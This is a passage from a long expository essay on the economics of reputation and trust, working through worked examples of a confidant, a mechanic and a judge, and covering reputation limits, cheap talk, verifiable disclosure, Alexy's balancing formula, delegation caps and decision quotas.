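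A confidant with a fixed rule and the same starting belief could face at most 13 months of doubt. The limit of 600 for a conditional policy is 46 times as large, but it counts something different, so a conditional policy doesn't necessarily take 46 times as long to establish. The fixed-rule limit counts only months in which friends thought a secret less than 80% safe, and each of those months uses up at least −log(0.8), or 0.22, of the budget of 3 that both limits share. The limit of 600 counts every forecast that is off by ten percentage points, whether or not the error stops anyone from confiding.

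The general formula also gives a higher limit than the confidant's case requires. If he really discloses 20% of secrets, expecting him to disclose 30% uses up about 0.026 of the budget, and any larger error, or an equally large one in the other direction, uses more. His limit is therefore about 116 periods instead of 600. But neither figure includes the time friends need to rule out other commitment types. Luo and Wolitzky prove that this time doesn't depend on his patience, but they give no formula for it. Friends may also need forecasts accurate to well within ten points before they can safely infer his policy, and halving η raises the limit from 600 to about 2,400.

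Six hundred monthly secrets would take fifty years. If the confidant values next month at 0.99 of this one, everything he earns after those fifty years is worth only about 0.2% of his total, so the guarantee means almost nothing to him. It means more to someone who acts every day, such as the chef, for whom 600 periods is less than two years. The risk that the relationship ends early, the subject of *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, weakens the guarantee further. With a 1% risk of ending each month, a relationship would last 100 months on average.

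### Gossip and warnings

What follows applies Luo and Wolitzky's condition to confidants, whom they don't discuss. Like the fixed-rule limit, this application assumes that friends see a confidant's conduct even when they tell him nothing. A school nurse might satisfy this assumption, because some pupils have nobody else to tell.

Suppose that preventing a serious harm is worth 4 to him and that he could sell a piece of harmless gossip for 3. He passes the test, because he would rather use a disclosure to give a warning. If the gossip sells for 5, he fails. His friends will then expect a rational man with his record to have sold gossip and kept quiet about dangers, and they will be right to tell him nothing, even if he sincerely intends to keep gossip private and warn people of dangers.

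The price of gossip varies, so strictly the policy passes only if his least rewarding warning is worth more to him than his most tempting piece of gossip. Suppose one secret in a hundred concerns a celebrity and would sell for 10, while the other harmless ones would sell for 3. He would do best to sell the celebrity's secret and keep quiet about one danger. He would still handle 98% of secrets properly, so most of his friends could keep confiding in him, though the celebrity shouldn't.

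A bond that he forfeits at every disclosure doesn't help him pass, because it takes the same amount away from warnings and gossip. Gossip worth 1 more than a warning is still worth 1 more afterwards. Guilt can help, since he feels it only when he leaks something harmless. If guilt cancels 2 of the 5 he earns from selling gossip, gossip is worth 3, less than the 4 a warning is worth, and he passes.

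The tribunal that believes half of all invented dangers and rejects one genuine danger in five can also help. With a bond of 4, he expects to lose 2 by leaking gossip and 0.8 by giving a warning. Gossip is then worth 3 and a warning 3.2, so he passes by a small margin even if the tribunal never tells his friends what it decided. (Publishing verified reasons would do more, since friends could then check the exceptions themselves.)

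An absolute rule avoids the problem of unseen reasons because it allows no exceptions. A confidant who never discloses anything has no disclosures to shift from one secret to another, so only one policy fits his record. Someone who can sell gossip for 5 can therefore still earn a reputation for complete silence, although he can't earn one for giving only warranted warnings. Similarly, a chef whose care costs less on bad days could promise to cook carefully every day. If care costs him 0.5 on bad days, he earns 1 on good days and 1.5 on bad ones, or 1.25 on average. Customers still gain 0.5 on average, so they will eat there once they believe him. He can secure that average only if customers initially thought he might be committed to daily care.

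When a trustee has an incentive to betray their trust, people may believe only an absolute rule. Whether that rule is useful to them depends on the game. The friend may be content with silence, but the defender's neighbours are not deterred if he fights whatever they do.

### An honest mechanic with a bad reputation

Even an expert who wants to make only warranted exceptions may avoid making them to protect his reputation. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model an expert whose concern to look honest eliminates all the gains he and his customers could have made from dealing with each other.

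*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), another set of MIT lecture notes, describes the model using the example of a mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A customer gains u from the right repair and loses a larger amount, w, from the wrong one. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is dishonest and replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs he has done before, but not which ones the cars needed.

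Suppose u is 1, w is 2, and customers think there is a 1% chance that a mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is dishonest. A single tune-up proves that he is honest. Customers stop hiring him if the chance that he is dishonest rises above two-thirds, which happens after eight replacements in a row.

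1. Suppose he has begun with seven replacements and the eighth car also needs an engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 now but nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 now but proves his honesty and can gain 1 from every later customer.
2. If he values each period at more than 0.75 of the one before, he does the tune-up. In general the cutoff is (u + w) / (2u + w).
3. The eighth customer sees this coming. An honest mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a dishonest one will give her a new engine. Either way he does the right repair only half the time, and she loses 0.5 on average, so she doesn't hire him.
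4. Seven replacements are now enough to end his business, so he faces the same temptation after six. The argument continues back to the first customer, who doesn't hire him either.

This happens even though the first customer is 99% sure he is honest. The argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is honest. Without that assumption, some customers may hire him, but Ely and Välimäki showed that an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient. If nobody suspected him of dishonesty, he could do the right repair every time and earn 1.

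Stephen Morris had found a similar effect in 2001. He considered an adviser who shares the interests of the person she advises but fears seeming biased. If she cares much more about being believed next time than about today's decision, her advice today conveys no information.

### Why the two results differ

The mechanic easily passes Luo and Wolitzky's test. He gains by replacing an engine that needs it and loses by replacing one that doesn't, so nobody should suspect him of making the right number of replacements on the wrong cars. He still fails to earn trust because customers stop learning about him once they stop hiring him. If he replaces the eighth engine, they stop hiring him, and he can't show that he is honest by doing a tune-up later.

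Luo and Wolitzky assume that people sometimes have to hire the expert, so his record continues. Suppose a few motorists break down near the mechanic's garage every year and have no alternative. He can then replace an engine that needs it, knowing a later tune-up will show he is honest. If customers also think he might be a type committed to doing the right repair, Luo and Wolitzky's result applies and a patient mechanic earns nearly 1.

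Adding that committed type isn't enough if customers can always stay away. In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) found that reputation does harm when participation is optional and anything that would encourage it might also be taken for a sign of a bad type. By Wolitzky's account of their results, a mechanic committed to correct repairs can rescue the market if customers think he is much more likely than the dishonest one. But as both become very unlikely, the factor by which the committed mechanic must be more likely grows without limit. An honest mechanic still gives somebody the wrong repair at the critical moment to distinguish himself from the dishonest one.

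The confidant's case differs from the mechanic's because complete silence never looks like gossiping. If his friends fear that he might be a gossip who tells everything, he can protect his reputation by withholding a warranted warning. If only 10% of secrets are dangerous, his friends will still confide in him, unlike motorists who expect only tune-ups, because he handles 90% of secrets properly even if they count each missing warning as a breach. The people he would have warned bear the harm. A weighing agent who worries enough about his reputation may therefore end up behaving like an absolute agent.

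### Other types with the same record

Knowing what a rational agent would do doesn't help trustors rule out a commitment type who ignores his own interests. Suppose friends think the confidant might be someone who discloses 20% of secrets at random. They can't tell this type from the weighing agent by his record. If these are the only two possibilities, friends will confide only if they think there is at least a 37.5% chance that he is the weighing agent, since 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.68 is 0.8, the minimum they require.

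Such an exact match would be a coincidence for the confidant, because he doesn't control how many secrets are dangerous. A type who discloses 25% at random would eventually reveal himself. Matches are a more serious problem for the defender, because how often he fights depends on how often his neighbours attack, which depends on what they believe about him.

Luo and Wolitzky deal with matches by measuring how salient the promised policy is. Let m be the initial weight on the type committed to it, as a share of all commitment types that could produce the same record, and let c be the share above which trustors are sure to respond as he hopes. The salience is

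β = (m − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if m is below c. A patient agent is sure of at least β times his payoff when people believe in the policy, plus 1 − β times his payoff when they draw the worst conclusion that fits his record.

Suppose a defender's reports are right 90% of the time, g and l both equal 1, and the only rival type fights 10% of the time regardless of what he hears. Then c is 0.625. If m is 0.9, β is about 0.73 and the defender is guaranteed at least 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.69. If m is 0.7, β is only 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 0.26, which is less than he would get by never fighting. The defender therefore benefits when people think it unlikely that anyone would fight at random.

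### What trustors have to know already

The main result also assumes that trustors know the rational agent's payoffs, although they don't know whether he is rational or committed. This is a strong assumption when motives are hidden. A friend may not know whether her confidant would sell gossip for 3 or for 5, and his price determines whether he passes. Luo and Wolitzky can allow for several rational types if all of them would most like to commit to the same policy and that policy is confound-defeating for each type. They leave open what happens when some types pass and others fail.

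The circumstances must also change independently between periods. If they persist, people learn about them, as well as about the agent, from the record. Suppose only the confidant knows whether he works in an unusually violent neighbourhood. If he discloses many secrets, people may decide that he gossips or that the neighbourhood is dangerous, and either belief may change how they deal with him. In *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, Pei (2018) studied a patient player who knows a lasting fact that matters to everyone he deals with, and found that building a reputation can conflict with what he wants people to believe about that fact. Luo and Wolitzky note that Pei's results for a game like the chef's roughly agree with theirs, although the favourable case needs an extra condition on people's initial beliefs.

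People may also misread the record itself. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) considers a firm that makes green products for consumers who don't know how far to trust its eco-labels. Good conduct under one kind of labelling can produce the same evidence as bad conduct under another, so even a patient firm that consumers think might be committed to good conduct can earn much less than its Stackelberg payoff. The firm can be sure of that payoff if consumers think it might be a type that keeps switching between teaching them how to read the labels and doing what they are willing to pay for.

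A small mistake about what a committed person's record should look like can remove the benefit of building a reputation. In an example from *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026), consumers see only whether each product turned out well, which happens 90% of the time when the firm works hard and 50% when it doesn't. A patient firm could earn about 2 by building a reputation for hard work. But if consumers believe that a committed firm would get good results 91% of the time, no amount of work can produce the record they are looking for. The firm then earns at most 1.75, the same as if everyone knew it wasn't committed.

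Vong finds that some form of reputation survives if the trustee can produce the record people expect. A confidant who makes exceptions can usually do that, since he can disclose more secrets or fewer. Vong's model has no private circumstances, so applying it to the confidant is speculative. But suppose that 20% of secrets are dangerous enough to warrant a warning, and his friends believe the figure is 15%. To match the record they expect from someone who weighs each secret honestly, he could disclose only 15%, and would have to withhold a quarter of the warranted warnings.

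## What publishing the method and the reasons adds

Friends who see only how often a confidant discloses secrets have to guess why he does it. He could tell them, and there are three degrees of openness he might choose:

- He can announce that he weighs loyalty against danger.
- He can publish his method, for instance that he scores harms out of 100 and discloses a secret only if silence would cause a harm of at least 50.
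- He can let somebody else verify the facts he fed into the method.

A man who only announces that he weighs loyalty against other considerations could still pass on every secret and say that loyalty had weighed less each time. If he publishes his method, a friend who knew the facts could repeat his calculation and catch any departure from it. But she rarely knows the facts, so an opportunist can still invent a danger, even if the method is a program she can read. A lawyer bound to silence could check for this without exposing the secret to everyone, by investigating each disclosure and reporting only whether the danger was real.

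### Counting cases

Suppose a friend thinks her confidant equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, and she wants odds of 20 to 1 before she makes up her mind. Take the absolute rule first. An honest agent never breaks it, an opportunist breaks it in 10% of cases, and she sees every breach. The first breach exposes the opportunist, on average after 10 cases. An honest agent has to wait until his clean record would be a strange coincidence for an opportunist. Each clean case multiplies the odds in his favour by 1/0.9, so the number of cases he needs is

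log(20) / log(1/0.9) = 2.996 / 0.105 ≈ 28.4.

After 29 clean cases, then, she can clear him. An opportunist has about a 95% chance of having exposed himself by that point.

A weighing agent makes warranted exceptions in 10% of cases. Let the opportunist make the same exceptions and sell another 10% of secrets, so that he discloses 20% in all. If the friend can only count, each disclosure halves the odds that her confidant is honest (0.1/0.2), and each silence multiplies them by 1.125 (0.9/0.8). When he is in fact honest, the logarithm of the odds rises in an average case by

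0.9 × log(1.125) + 0.1 × log(0.5) = 0.1060 − 0.0693 = 0.0367.

With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 3.00 nats, so clearing him takes about 3.00 / 0.0367, or 82 cases. Exposing a real opportunist takes about 67 cases, at 0.0444 nats a case, compared with 10 cases under an absolute rule.

If someone verifies every reason, an unwarranted disclosure exposes the opportunist at once. A genuine warning doesn't change the odds, because both types give them equally often. Only silences move the odds towards honesty, by 0.1060 nats in an average case, and the figure is 29 again.

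| What the friend learns | Cases needed to clear an honest agent |
|---|---|
| Every breach of an absolute rule | 29 |
| How often a weighing agent discloses | 82 |
| The same, plus a check on a random half of his reasons | 42 |
| The same, plus an unreliable check on all his reasons | 71 |
| The same, plus a correct check on all his reasons | 29 |

The unreliable check is the earlier tribunal, which believes half of all invented dangers and rejects one in five genuine ones. It saves the friend 11 cases, while a correct check on half the reasons saves her 40.

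These figures assume that cases are independent, that she starts from even odds, and that she knows how often each type would disclose. If she instead gave him a 5% chance of being honest at the start, she would need 57 cases rather than 29, and 162 rather than 82. Counting disclosures helps her only if he has published his method and she knows roughly how often it calls for one, because otherwise 20% looks no worse than 10%.

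The assumption most likely to fail is that the opportunist keeps disclosing too much. If he replaced half his warnings with gossip, he would disclose 10% of secrets, like the honest agent, and counting disclosures would not expose him. Checking the reasons would still tell them apart. Each genuine warning would then double the odds of honesty, and an honest agent would need about 43 cases. Luo and Wolitzky note that when partners can see past circumstances as well as past actions, the standard reputation results already guarantee a patient player what he could earn from his best policy, whether or not that policy depends on circumstances, so he no longer needs preferences that would make people guess his reasons correctly.

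### Why unchecked reasons stay vague

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose that after a disclosure, the confidant tells his friend how serious the danger was on his scale from 0 to 100, where every score is equally likely. She wants an accurate estimate, but he wants hers to be 10 points too high so that his disclosure looks better justified. She can't believe an exact figure from him, but she can believe a vague one, as is true of the public when it hears the central bank's forecast.

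If he says "below 30", she estimates 15, and if he says "above 30", she estimates 65. When the true score is 30, he would like her to think it is 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 he prefers the lower estimate and above 30 the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of 10 he can credibly report at most two ranges. With a bias of 2 he could report five, and with a bias of 25 or more he can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

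An opportunist who has sold his friend's secret wants her to believe the danger was serious, whether or not it was, so he always gives the higher report. Because she can't tell him from an honest confidant, she has to discount the honest one's explanation too. Publishing the method doesn't solve this problem. It even helps the opportunist decide what to say, because once he knows the threshold is 50, he can claim 60.

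### Why checkable reasons tend to come out

Other models assume that people can withhold information but can't lie about it, perhaps because lying would require forging a document. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. In such models, silence becomes evidence. For example, the confidant now holds proof of the score and wants to seem as justified as possible.

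1. Suppose his friend assumes that a disclosure without proof had an average score, 50. Anyone with proof of a higher score will show it.
2. Confidants who show nothing must then have scores below 50, with an average of 25. Anyone with proof of more than 25 will now show it.
3. The same reasoning repeats until only the confidant with a score of zero has nothing to gain by showing his proof.

The friend doesn't have to compel anybody to explain himself, as long as she is suspicious of people who don't and knows that they have proof. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer would wonder what the charts he didn't show would look like.

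The reasoning stops early if an honest person may have no proof to offer. A confidant often can't prove the danger without identifying the person he was protecting. If he has no proof he can share half the time, regardless of his score, he does best to show only scores above about 41. His friend will estimate 41 whenever he shows nothing, because she can't tell confidants with weak reasons from those with good reasons they can't share. The lawyer sworn to silence would help here as well, because a confidant who can show her the proof in private can't use secrecy as an excuse.

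Making advisers more open about their motives can make them less open about facts. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies a seller who decides what to tell buyers about an object's value. Buyers don't know how much he would profit from the sale, and he uses what he discloses to steer them towards the more profitable objects. A rule that made him reveal his profit would end the steering, but it could also remove his reason to disclose anything about value. Buyers may therefore be worse off when they know his motives. Similarly, the friend should care more about getting the facts checked than about learning what her confidant stood to gain.

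### A reputation for doing what one announces

A trustee can also avoid explaining his reasons by announcing what he will do and then doing it. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) examines how much he can gain from a record of doing so. In the model, the honest type chooses announcements that serve his interests but always keeps his word, while the opportunistic type may announce one thing and do another. Both have the same payoffs. Each new partner hears the current announcement and knows whether past announcements matched past actions, but never learns the circumstances.

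Their main example is a firm whose costs vary. Selling high quality to a customer earns the firm 1 when it is cheap to supply and loses it 1 when it is expensive. Selling low quality to a trusting customer always earns 2. The customer gains 2 from high quality and loses 2 from low. Suppose high quality is cheap three-quarters of the time. A firm that protects a reputation for high quality every day may average only 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. If customers trust its announcements, it can average 0.75 by promising high quality on cheap days and admitting to low quality on expensive days, when customers stay away.

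An honest firm can still fail to earn this trust. If customers take a promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist, the honest firm avoids making such promises, only opportunists would make them, and the suspicion confirms itself. Nobody buys and the firm earns nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a patient firm escapes this trap if each action is occasionally the only one available. A contractor who falls ill can't do good work, and a factory expecting an inspector can't risk bad work. The honest firm then sometimes has to promise high quality, so the promise alone can't prove bad faith. Whenever customers doubt a promise and the firm keeps it, their trust grows, so they can't go on doubting it indefinitely. If each restriction applies 1% of the time, a sufficiently patient firm of either type is sure of at least

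0.99 × 0.75 − 7 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.725.

Such a record is easy to keep because it contains only one fact about each deal. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that in the retail markets of developing countries, word of mouth preserves whether sellers kept their promises but not the details of what they offered. Their result still holds if each customer also sees the details of a limited number of past deals. They mention the investment bank First Boston, which lost key staff to a rival, Merrill Lynch, because it broke a promise of high bonuses in the early 1990s.

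This would be harder for the confidant than for the firm. The firm knows its costs before it makes an announcement, but the confidant learns of a danger only by hearing the secret, and by then it is too late for his friend to confide in someone else instead. He could first ask what the secret concerns in general terms, then say whether he can promise silence. Even so, his record would prove only that he does what he says. In the example, an honest firm sells poor goods whenever good ones cost too much, and an honest confidant might announce that he will warn nobody.

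### What consistency proves

Once a trustee publishes his decisions, other people can test whether those decisions are consistent with each other. The economist Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 what such a test can establish, using choices people make within a budget.

A guardian has $100 a month to spend on private lessons for two children, Ann and Ben. In January an hour costs $10 for Ann and $20 for Ben, and he buys 2 hours for her and 4 for him. He could have bought 4 for Ann and 2 for Ben for $80, so he apparently prefers the split that gives Ben more. In February the prices swap. He now buys 4 hours for Ann and 2 for Ben, although January's split would have cost $80. No stable ranking in which more lessons are better can explain both choices.

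Afriat proved that a finite set of choices fits some stable ranking of this kind exactly when no chain of those choices, however long, produces such a contradiction. A trustee who passes this test is behaving as if he had fixed priorities, which helps other people predict him, but those priorities may be wrong. A guardian who spends everything on Ann, buying 10 hours in January and 5 in February, passes even if her uncle is bribing him to do it. The central bank that always gave the same weight to the gain from surprise inflation was also consistent.

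Failing the test doesn't prove dishonesty either. The guardian may have kept the same priorities but learned in February that Ann was falling behind. The test can also be too easy to pass. If all lessons had become cheaper in February and he had spent the full $100 each month, no two of his choices could have contradicted each other.

A published method allows a stricter test, because the trustee's choices must then fit one particular ranking, whereas otherwise any ranking would do. If the guardian had announced that he would give the children equal hours, January's accounts alone would have shown that he didn't. The friend can compare her confidant's verified disclosures with his threshold of 50, but she must still decide for herself whether 50 is the right threshold.

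### Rules and balancing in court

Courts publish their reasons, and higher courts and critics check them for mistakes. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether published reasons can bind a judge who openly weighs competing considerations.

In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), United States Supreme Court Justice Scalia argued that a judge who adopts a general rule constrains himself as well as the lower courts, because he must still apply it when the facts of the next case make him dislike the result. "Only by announcing rules do we hedge ourselves in," he wrote. A judge who finds "on balance" that somebody broke the law stays free to find the opposite next time. Critics are the main check on arbitrary judges, and they can hardly show that two opinions conflict if each rests on the totality of the circumstances.

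He had three other reasons. People want to see that courts treat them equally, and they won't be satisfied to hear that their case came out differently from an earlier one because it had ten relevant factors instead of nine. They also need to know the law in advance. Finally, rules give judges courage, because it is easier to free a hated convict when a clear precedent requires it than when the reason is that, on balance, his line-up may have been unfair.

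Scalia accepted that every rule fits some cases badly. *On the Origin of Rules (With Apologies to Darwin)* (Strauss, 2008) quotes him admitting that balancing tests would always exist and that he would probably write some himself. His argument for rules is strongest against a judge who says only that he weighs the considerations. It is much weaker against a confidant with a published threshold and verified facts, because outsiders can show exactly where the confidant departed from his method.

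The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to give constitutional balancing a comparable structure. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses the weight of one principle relative to another as

(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂).

I₁ is how badly a measure would interfere with the first principle, and I₂ is how badly not taking the measure would harm the second. W is each principle's general importance, and R is the reliability of the factual claims on each side. Light, moderate and serious interferences count as 1, 2 and 4, while reliability can be 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If the result is above 1, the first principle takes precedence, and if it is below 1, the second does. At exactly 1, the formula doesn't settle the matter, and the legislature may choose.

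Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban on cannabis although it found the legislature's evidence that the ban was necessary no better than "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. The ban certainly restricted liberty, so reliability on that side is 1. Alexy treats the two principles as equally important in general, so the W terms cancel. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the weight of liberty was

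(I₁ × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = I₁ / 2.

The court upheld the ban, so this can't have exceeded 1, and I₁ can't have exceeded 2. So the judges must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty. A critic can now ask whether they grade other criminal bans the same way, the kind of comparison Scalia thought balancing made impossible.

The result still depends on the grades. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges have no rational standards for weighing, so they do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively". In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (2003), Alexy replies with a case in which the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It graded the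 first insult as moderate at most and the second as serious, so it allowed damages only for the second. Alexy points out that the judges gave reasons for these grades, and others can dispute those reasons. That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but he accepts that the formula can't justify the grades that go into it.

Judges may also decide cases in some other way. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account only partly fits the German court's case law, and fits particularly badly where the court struck down a statute. A critic who relied on the formula to predict those rulings would be checking the judges against a method they hadn't used.

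### How consistently lawyers and judges balance

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an experiment on what influences experts when they weigh benefits against harm to people's rights. The researchers asked 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics whether planned killings of suspected terrorists were proportionate, meaning roughly that the benefits justified the harm. They varied the facts of the operations. Experts were 20 percentage points more likely to approve an operation that would prevent an attack than one that would punish a past attack, and about 24 points more likely to approve when the target's car was outside a town, where fewer bystanders were at risk. The severity of the attack being prevented made no significant difference, although it should matter a great deal.

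Politics mattered more than any of these facts. After adjusting for other differences, experts who called themselves hawks approved 90.9% of the time, those in the centre 78.1% and doves 52.1%. The researchers couldn't assign people their politics, so this is a correlation, and few subjects divide Israelis as sharply as counter-terrorism. Yet the facts changed hawks' and doves' approval rates by similar amounts, as one would expect if both groups weighed the same considerations from different starting points. A client who had read the doctrine would also have needed to know the expert's politics to predict the verdict.

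A more detailed method didn't make experts more responsive to the facts or reduce the influence of their politics, though it made approval less likely. Answers using this method covered every stage of the official test, including whether the operation served a worthy aim and whether a less harmful alternative existed, while the others covered only the final balancing.

Practising judges did better in an experiment on a narrower question, whether the wording of a case affects rulings. Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, gave administrative judges, law students and other students the same legal cases in different wordings. The wording had very little effect on the judges' proportionality rulings, though other biases still affected them in tasks that didn't involve proportionality. This is a modest kind of consistency, since a hawkish and a dovish judge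 could both ignore the wording and still disagree about every case.

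## Limiting discretion with bounds and quotas

Israeli experts' politics affected their verdicts even when they followed a detailed published method. A trustor who can neither see a trustee's motives nor check his reasons can still limit what he may do, by capping each decision or rationing the exceptions he makes. Such limits range from an absolute rule to full discretion, and she often does better with something in between.

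### The best cap

In Bengt Holmström's 1977 delegation model, someone who depends on a well-informed person's decision chooses beforehand which actions that person may take. Neither pays the other.

Suppose the confidant decides how much of each secret to pass on, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything, including names). The right amount for each secret is θ, which only he can judge and which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. He likes to talk, so he would choose θ + b, where b is his bias. His friend's loss is the square of the difference between the amount the confidant passes on and θ.

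If he has full freedom, he always passes on b too much and she loses b². If she prescribes one amount for every secret, the best she can do is 0.5, and she loses 1/12 on average. Her third option is a cap, c, below which he may do as he likes:

1. When a secret calls for less than c − b, the cap doesn't affect him. He passes on b too much and she loses b².
2. When it calls for more, he passes on c and she loses (c − θ)².
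3. Over all secrets, her average loss is b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.
4. Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The loss is smallest where the two terms are equal, at c = 1 − b.

If b is 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. He reaches it whenever a secret calls for more than 0.8. Those secrets call for 0.9 on average, so the cap corrects his bias in exactly the cases where it applies. Her loss is b² − 4b³/3, which compares with the alternatives as follows:

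| Bias | Full freedom | Best cap | One fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A fixed amount is better for her than full freedom only when his bias exceeds about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. It is never better than the best cap. When the bias is 0.5 or more, the two give the same result, because the best cap is so low that he always reaches it. With a bias of 0.1, her loss under a fixed amount is more than eight times her loss under full freedom.

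To set this cap, the friend has to know how biased her confidant is. If his bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.78. That is slightly stricter than the 0.8 his average bias would suggest, because larger errors hurt her disproportionately more. She also has to know the direction of the bias, since a cap does not restrain a confidant who tells people too little.

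### When a simple cap is enough

In this example, the friend would do worse if she also banned some amounts in the middle. If she bans a range of width w, a confidant who would have chosen an amount inside it moves to the nearer end. He moves up as often as down, so the ban doesn't reduce his bias, and the extra error adds w²/12 to her average loss in those cases.

The result would be different if every secret called for either complete silence (0) or full disclosure (1). Under any reasonable cap, a confidant with a bias of 0.3 would disclose 0.3 of each harmless secret, though these call for silence. If the person confiding in him allowed only 0 and 1, he would choose 0 for those secrets, because 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 1, and he would get every case right.

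Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) studied when a simple cap is best for someone limiting her own future choices. She expects to be tempted to overspend later, but she will also know more then about how badly she needs the money. Her best rule, under a certain condition, is a minimum level of saving, which caps her spending. The condition is roughly that greater needs don't become rare too abruptly, as they do when every secret is either harmless or grave. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe reached a similar result for their cap on inflation, and found that the cap should be tighter when the temptation to inflate is stronger. Frankel (2011) explains in *Aligned Delegation* that both papers in effect study a series of delegated decisions, and find conditions under which the decision-maker should be free to choose anything below a cutoff each time.

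A cap is less useful if the trustor doesn't know how often each circumstance arises. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, look for the rule that gives her the best guarantee whatever the frequencies are. The cap of 1 − b guarantees only that her average loss won't exceed b², which full freedom also guarantees. She can lower this limit a little by attaching a lottery over actions to each of his reports, because the added risk makes exaggerating less attractive. With a bias of 0.3, their best lotteries lower the limit from 0.09 to about 0.081. With a bias of 0.1, they make almost no difference.

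### Rationing exceptions

A quota limits many decisions together, rather than each one separately as a cap does. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) considered people who report private information about a large number of similar, independent problems. The frequencies of each person's reports must match the frequencies everyone expects. He can't exaggerate on every problem, so he does best by being as truthful as the quota allows. As the number of problems grows, the loss caused by his private information becomes negligible.

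The confidant from the earlier example either keeps a secret or discloses it. One secret in ten reveals a serious danger. Preventing a harm is worth 4 to him, and he can sell any harmless secret for 3, so with no limit he would disclose them all. If he hears 100 secrets and must disclose exactly 10 of his choice, he uses those disclosures on warnings, which are worth more to him than sales. His friends don't need to check his reasons or wait years for a record of how often he talks.

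Somebody does have to count, however. If half of all disclosures went unnoticed, a quota of 10 would allow about 20.

The friends could set a maximum of 10 instead of an exact number. An honest confidant would then not have to leak gossip in a quiet year, but one who sells secrets would still use up his allowance. An exact number also works on a confidant with the opposite bias, who would rather not bother to warn anyone.

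### The cost of chance

Even if 10% of secrets are dangerous in the long run, the number in any given 100 varies, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. With a quota of 10, the confidant has to keep quiet about three dangerous secrets if there are 13, and he fills his quota by selling three harmless ones if there are only 7.

On average, he mishandles about 2.4 secrets in 100, so confiding is worth about 0.88 to a friend who has accepted his terms, compared with 1 if he always followed the policy. But about one in every 25 sets of 100 secrets contains more than 15 dangerous ones, and then at least six people in danger get no warning.

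With 10,000 secrets, the standard deviation is 30. That is ten times as large as for 100 secrets, but as a share of the total it is only a tenth as large. He mishandles about 0.24% of the secrets. This assumes the secrets are independent. If they came in groups of four that were either all dangerous or all harmless, the standard deviation for 100 secrets would double to 6.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's result concerns very large numbers of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one of its bounds but confirmed that the share of lies approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, analyzed smaller numbers. In one example, a regulator limits how many patients a doctor may give opioid painkillers. If the doctor has 100 patients, then under a suitable quota no more than five of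 them get the wrong medication on average.

When there are only two kinds of case, the number of mistakes is the gap between the quota and the number of cases that warranted an exception. With more kinds, one mismatch can cause several mistakes, which Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose a teacher has to give ten As, ten Bs and ten Cs, but 11 students deserve an A, ten a B and nine a C. She could make one large mistake by giving an A student a C. If she dislikes large mistakes, she will instead make two smaller ones, giving the weakest A student a B and the weakest B student a C. Ball and Kattwinkel's upper limit on the share of wrong decisions is therefore the mismatch multiplied by one less than the number of kinds of case.

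### When the trustee's preferences are unknown

The friend in the quota example knew what gossip and warnings were worth to the confidant. Frankel instead considers a school that knows how much students' work varies but not whether a teacher is lenient, harsh or inclined to extreme grades. The school looks for the rule that would work best with the worst teacher it might have.

If the school knows only that a teacher prefers to give better work a higher grade, its best rule is to have her rank the students and then assign a fixed list of grades in that order. Lenient and harsh teachers would both rank the students honestly, as would someone who shared the school's aims. Frankel calls an arrangement with this property aligned delegation.

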